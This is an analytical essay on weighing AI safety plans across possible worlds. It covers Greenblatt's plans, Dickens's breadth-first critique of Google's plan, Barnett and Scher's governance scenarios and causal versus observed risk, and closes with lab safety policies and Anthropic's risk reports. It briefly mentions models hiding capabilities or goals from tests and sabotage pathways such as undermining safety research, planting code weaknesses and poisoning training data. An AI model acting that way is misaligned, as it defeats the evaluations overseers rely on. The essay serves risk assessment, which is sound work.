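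The problem is worse when several companies make the decision separately. Suppose training a certain model would do more harm than good, and each of five companies has a 20% chance of concluding the opposite. If their errors are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one company trains it. The companies that proceed will tend to be those with the most optimistic weights, so a company that finds it is more optimistic than its competitors has reason to doubt its judgement.

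### Priorities at different levels of political will

Greenblatt's plans prioritize different work depending on how much political will there is, from ten years of internationally agreed safety work under Plan A to whatever a small internal team can manage under Plan D. *Ten people on the inside* develops a case much like Plan D. It argues that if many companies deploy powerful AI at the same time, some will very likely be careless about misalignment, and that even ten thoughtful employees with a minimal budget could then reduce the risk substantially. Far more people who worry about these risks would be outside such a company than inside it, so outside researchers should prepare work that the insiders can easily adopt. A more responsible company would need this preparation less, because it could do the research itself.

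Someone using Greenblatt's plans can try either to increase political will or to reduce the risk with whatever will exists. Suppose Plan E, where almost nobody makes an effort, has a weight of 20%. Lowering the risk there from 75% to 65% would cut the total risk by 2.0 percentage points. So would moving three points of weight from Plan E to Plan A, where Greenblatt puts the risk at 7%. By this calculation, a campaign with a modest chance of bringing about cooperation could be worth as much as years of technical work, provided that the cooperation itself causes the lower risk in Plan A worlds.

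### Plans that need every condition to hold

In *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, Michael Dickens (2026) distinguishes plans by what happens when an assumption fails. A depth-first plan is a series of steps that each rely on a condition, so one false condition ruins it. A breadth-first plan includes other actions that still work if a condition is false.

Dickens's example of a depth-first plan is Google's April 2025 plan, which he considered the best published by any leading AI company. He lists eight conditions that must all hold for the plan to work, and says there are many more. For example, there must be no unexpectedly large jumps in ability, and there must be enough time to respond when new abilities appear. Google or somebody else must also know which abilities are dangerous, and tests must be able to reveal them.

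The other four conditions concern using AI to help solve alignment. People must be able to align the AI assistant, easily spot when it is misaligned, or supervise it well enough that its alignment doesn't matter. Google must devote enough computing power to the research, even when other uses could be more profitable. An AI that is good enough to help must not itself threaten human survival, and AI short of superintelligence must be able to solve alignment.

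If each of the eight conditions had a 90% chance of holding and they were independent, the plan would have a 43% chance of working. But assuming independence can be a mistake in a premise chain for success, just as it can in one for catastrophe. Suppose each condition has a 99% chance of holding in half of all worlds and an 81% chance in the other half. The average is still 90%, but the plan's chance of working rises to 55% because the conditions tend to hold in the same worlds.

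Having many fallback measures helps less than it seems to if they tend to fail in the same worlds, as layers of safety can. A planner should therefore look for fallbacks that fail in different worlds, not just for more of them.

Dickens is a little harsh on Google. He acknowledges that its plan has some breadth, since the condition about the AI assistant can be met in three ways. Google DeepMind's plan, set out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), also has two lines of defence against misalignment. The company tries to train a model that doesn't pursue harmful goals, then monitors the model and restricts its access in case the training has failed. Dickens drafted his article soon after Google published the plan, and he isn't sure that the article describes the companies' current plans.

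His criticism of the assumption about sudden jumps is stronger. Shah and colleagues allow for very rapid progress, but assume that general abilities won't leap ahead while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. This lets them test their methods step by step, rather than make them work for arbitrarily capable systems from the start. *On Google's Safety Plan* accepts this as the main case but calls for at least a rough plan for worlds where the assumption suddenly fails. If the plan is to raise an alarm, the company has to decide in advance who may raise it and what happens next, because there will be very little time and great pressure not to stop.

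Dickens considers Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) the broadest published plan. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers extinction a likely result of the current course. They describe four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and rate each on four kinds of risk.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
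|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt: countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work, and eventually use them | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project: the US government races for control of AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch: companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage: rival countries deter each other from advancing | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

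"Harmful lock-in" means bad conditions become permanent, for example under a stable worldwide dictatorship. Barnett and Scher recommend the Off Switch and Halt and reject the other three scenarios as reckless. They still list about 400 research questions covering every scenario, because people may not be able to choose which one they get. Some answers would be useful in several scenarios. For example, a way to measure the United States' lead would help both a national project and an international halt.

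The table gives no weights, and adding them would be hard. Barnett and Scher expect reality to be a mixture of the scenarios, and one scenario can turn into another. The ratings also leave out how difficult each scenario is to bring about, though Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among the drawbacks of a halt.

Dickens thinks an international halt depends on the fewest conditions. But he concedes in a footnote that the chance of all the conditions holding matters more than their number. A halt that depended only on an agreement with a 20% chance would be less likely to succeed than the plan with eight conditions, each 90% likely. It could still be worth pursuing alongside other plans, especially if the attempt didn't interfere with them.

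Dickens wants governments to give AI companies a list of possible futures, including different takeoff speeds, and require a plan for each. Companies could draw up these plans without agreeing on any weights. But they would need at least rough weights to decide how much to spend preparing for each future.

### Seeing a policy and causing it

The risk in worlds where a policy happens can be a poor guide to what the policy does. One reason, already seen with Plan A, is that governments may act mainly when the danger is obvious. In this invented case, a halt to AI development reduces the risk by half or more wherever it happens:

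| World type | Weight | Chance of a halt | Risk with a halt | Risk without a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger is obvious | 20% | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Danger is not obvious | 80% | 5% | 2% | 5% |

The average risk is 23% in worlds where a halt in AI development happens and 10% in the others. Three quarters of the halts take place in worlds where the danger is obvious, so it would be misleading to conclude from these figures that a halt more than doubles the risk.

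To find the effect of the halt, the estimator has to use the same weights on both sides:

Risk seen with the policy = Σ P(w | policy) × P(C | w, policy)

Risk if the policy is brought about = Σ P(w) × P(C | w, policy)

The risk would be 7.6% if a halt happened in every world and 16.0% if it happened in none, so bringing about a halt lowers the risk by 8.4 points. This estimate is valid only if the world types capture everything that affects both the chance of a halt and the risk. If competent governments were more likely to halt development and also better at handling accidents, an analyst would need to sort the worlds by competence too.

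She also mustn't hold fixed anything the policy changes. If a halt would reduce the risk mainly by slowing takeoff, she would leave out most of its benefit by comparing worlds with and without a halt at the same takeoff speed.

A campaign for a halt would remove much less than 8.4 points of risk, because it would only make a halt somewhat more likely. If the campaign raised the chance of a halt by ten percentage points in both worlds, it would remove 0.84 points. The world where the danger is obvious would account for 0.60 of those points, even though it has only a fifth of the weight. A campaigner might therefore do best to prepare an agreement that governments could adopt quickly after an alarming event.

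### What the laboratories' documents contain

The companies' formal safety policies rely mainly on thresholds. According to *All the labs AI safety plans*, a 2025 overview, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework share one general approach. Each company promises to test its models for dangerous capabilities and to add safeguards if it finds them. This approach needs no weights, because the company responds to test results and doesn't have to judge how likely each kind of world is. But it relies on the tests, which will be least reliable in worlds where models hide what they can do.

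Some documents vary the plan with circumstances. The 2026 version of Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do on its own from what it would like every developer to be required to do, so in effect it plans for two political worlds. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the policy, points out that the rules for everyone are meant to describe what would keep the whole industry safe. If Anthropic does less than that because its competitors won't join in, it isn't doing enough by its own standard.

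Google DeepMind's approach also depends on beliefs about the world, but Shah and colleagues state them as assumptions. They find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, for example, so they prefer safeguards that developers can quickly add to current training methods. They sort risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, which are harms that no single person or system causes. These categories can overlap and don't cover every risk, so the method couldn't assign weights to them.

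Anthropic's risk reports come closest to a mixture estimate, but they give the probabilities in words. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

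Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues for this rating by distinguishing three kinds of misalignment that its models might have: known; unknown but limited to certain contexts; and unknown, severe and pervasive. Anthropic considers the last kind "very unlikely" and judges that, if it were present, catastrophic harm from it would be "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

These two judgements work like a weight and a within-world risk, although they describe particular models rather than how hard alignment is in general. Because they are expressed in words, the result is vague. If "very unlikely" means between 1% and 5%, and "somewhat likely" means between 55% and 75%, the most this kind of misalignment could add to the risk is between 0.25% and 2.25%.

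The report bases its conclusion that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" on four weaker claims, each of which makes it "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The claims draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and an assessment of those models' alignment. How strongly they support the conclusion together depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose the starting probability of pervasive misalignment is 20%, and each piece of evidence is twice as likely if the misalignment is absent as if it is present. Four independent pieces lower the probability to 1.5%. If all four would be misleading for the same reason, such as the models being good at hiding their goals, they count as one piece and lower the probability only to 11%.

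In another of its risk assessments, Anthropic considers eight pathways to harm, such as sabotaging safety research, leaving hidden weaknesses in code, and poisoning the training data of future models. These are failure scenarios rather than world types, and one model could follow several of them, so adding up their risks would count some catastrophes more than once.

Outsiders have had limited means of checking Anthropic's judgements. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) carried out a fairly light review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions. Reviewers who have only the report can judge whether its argument holds together but can't independently test the evidence behind a word such as "unlikely".
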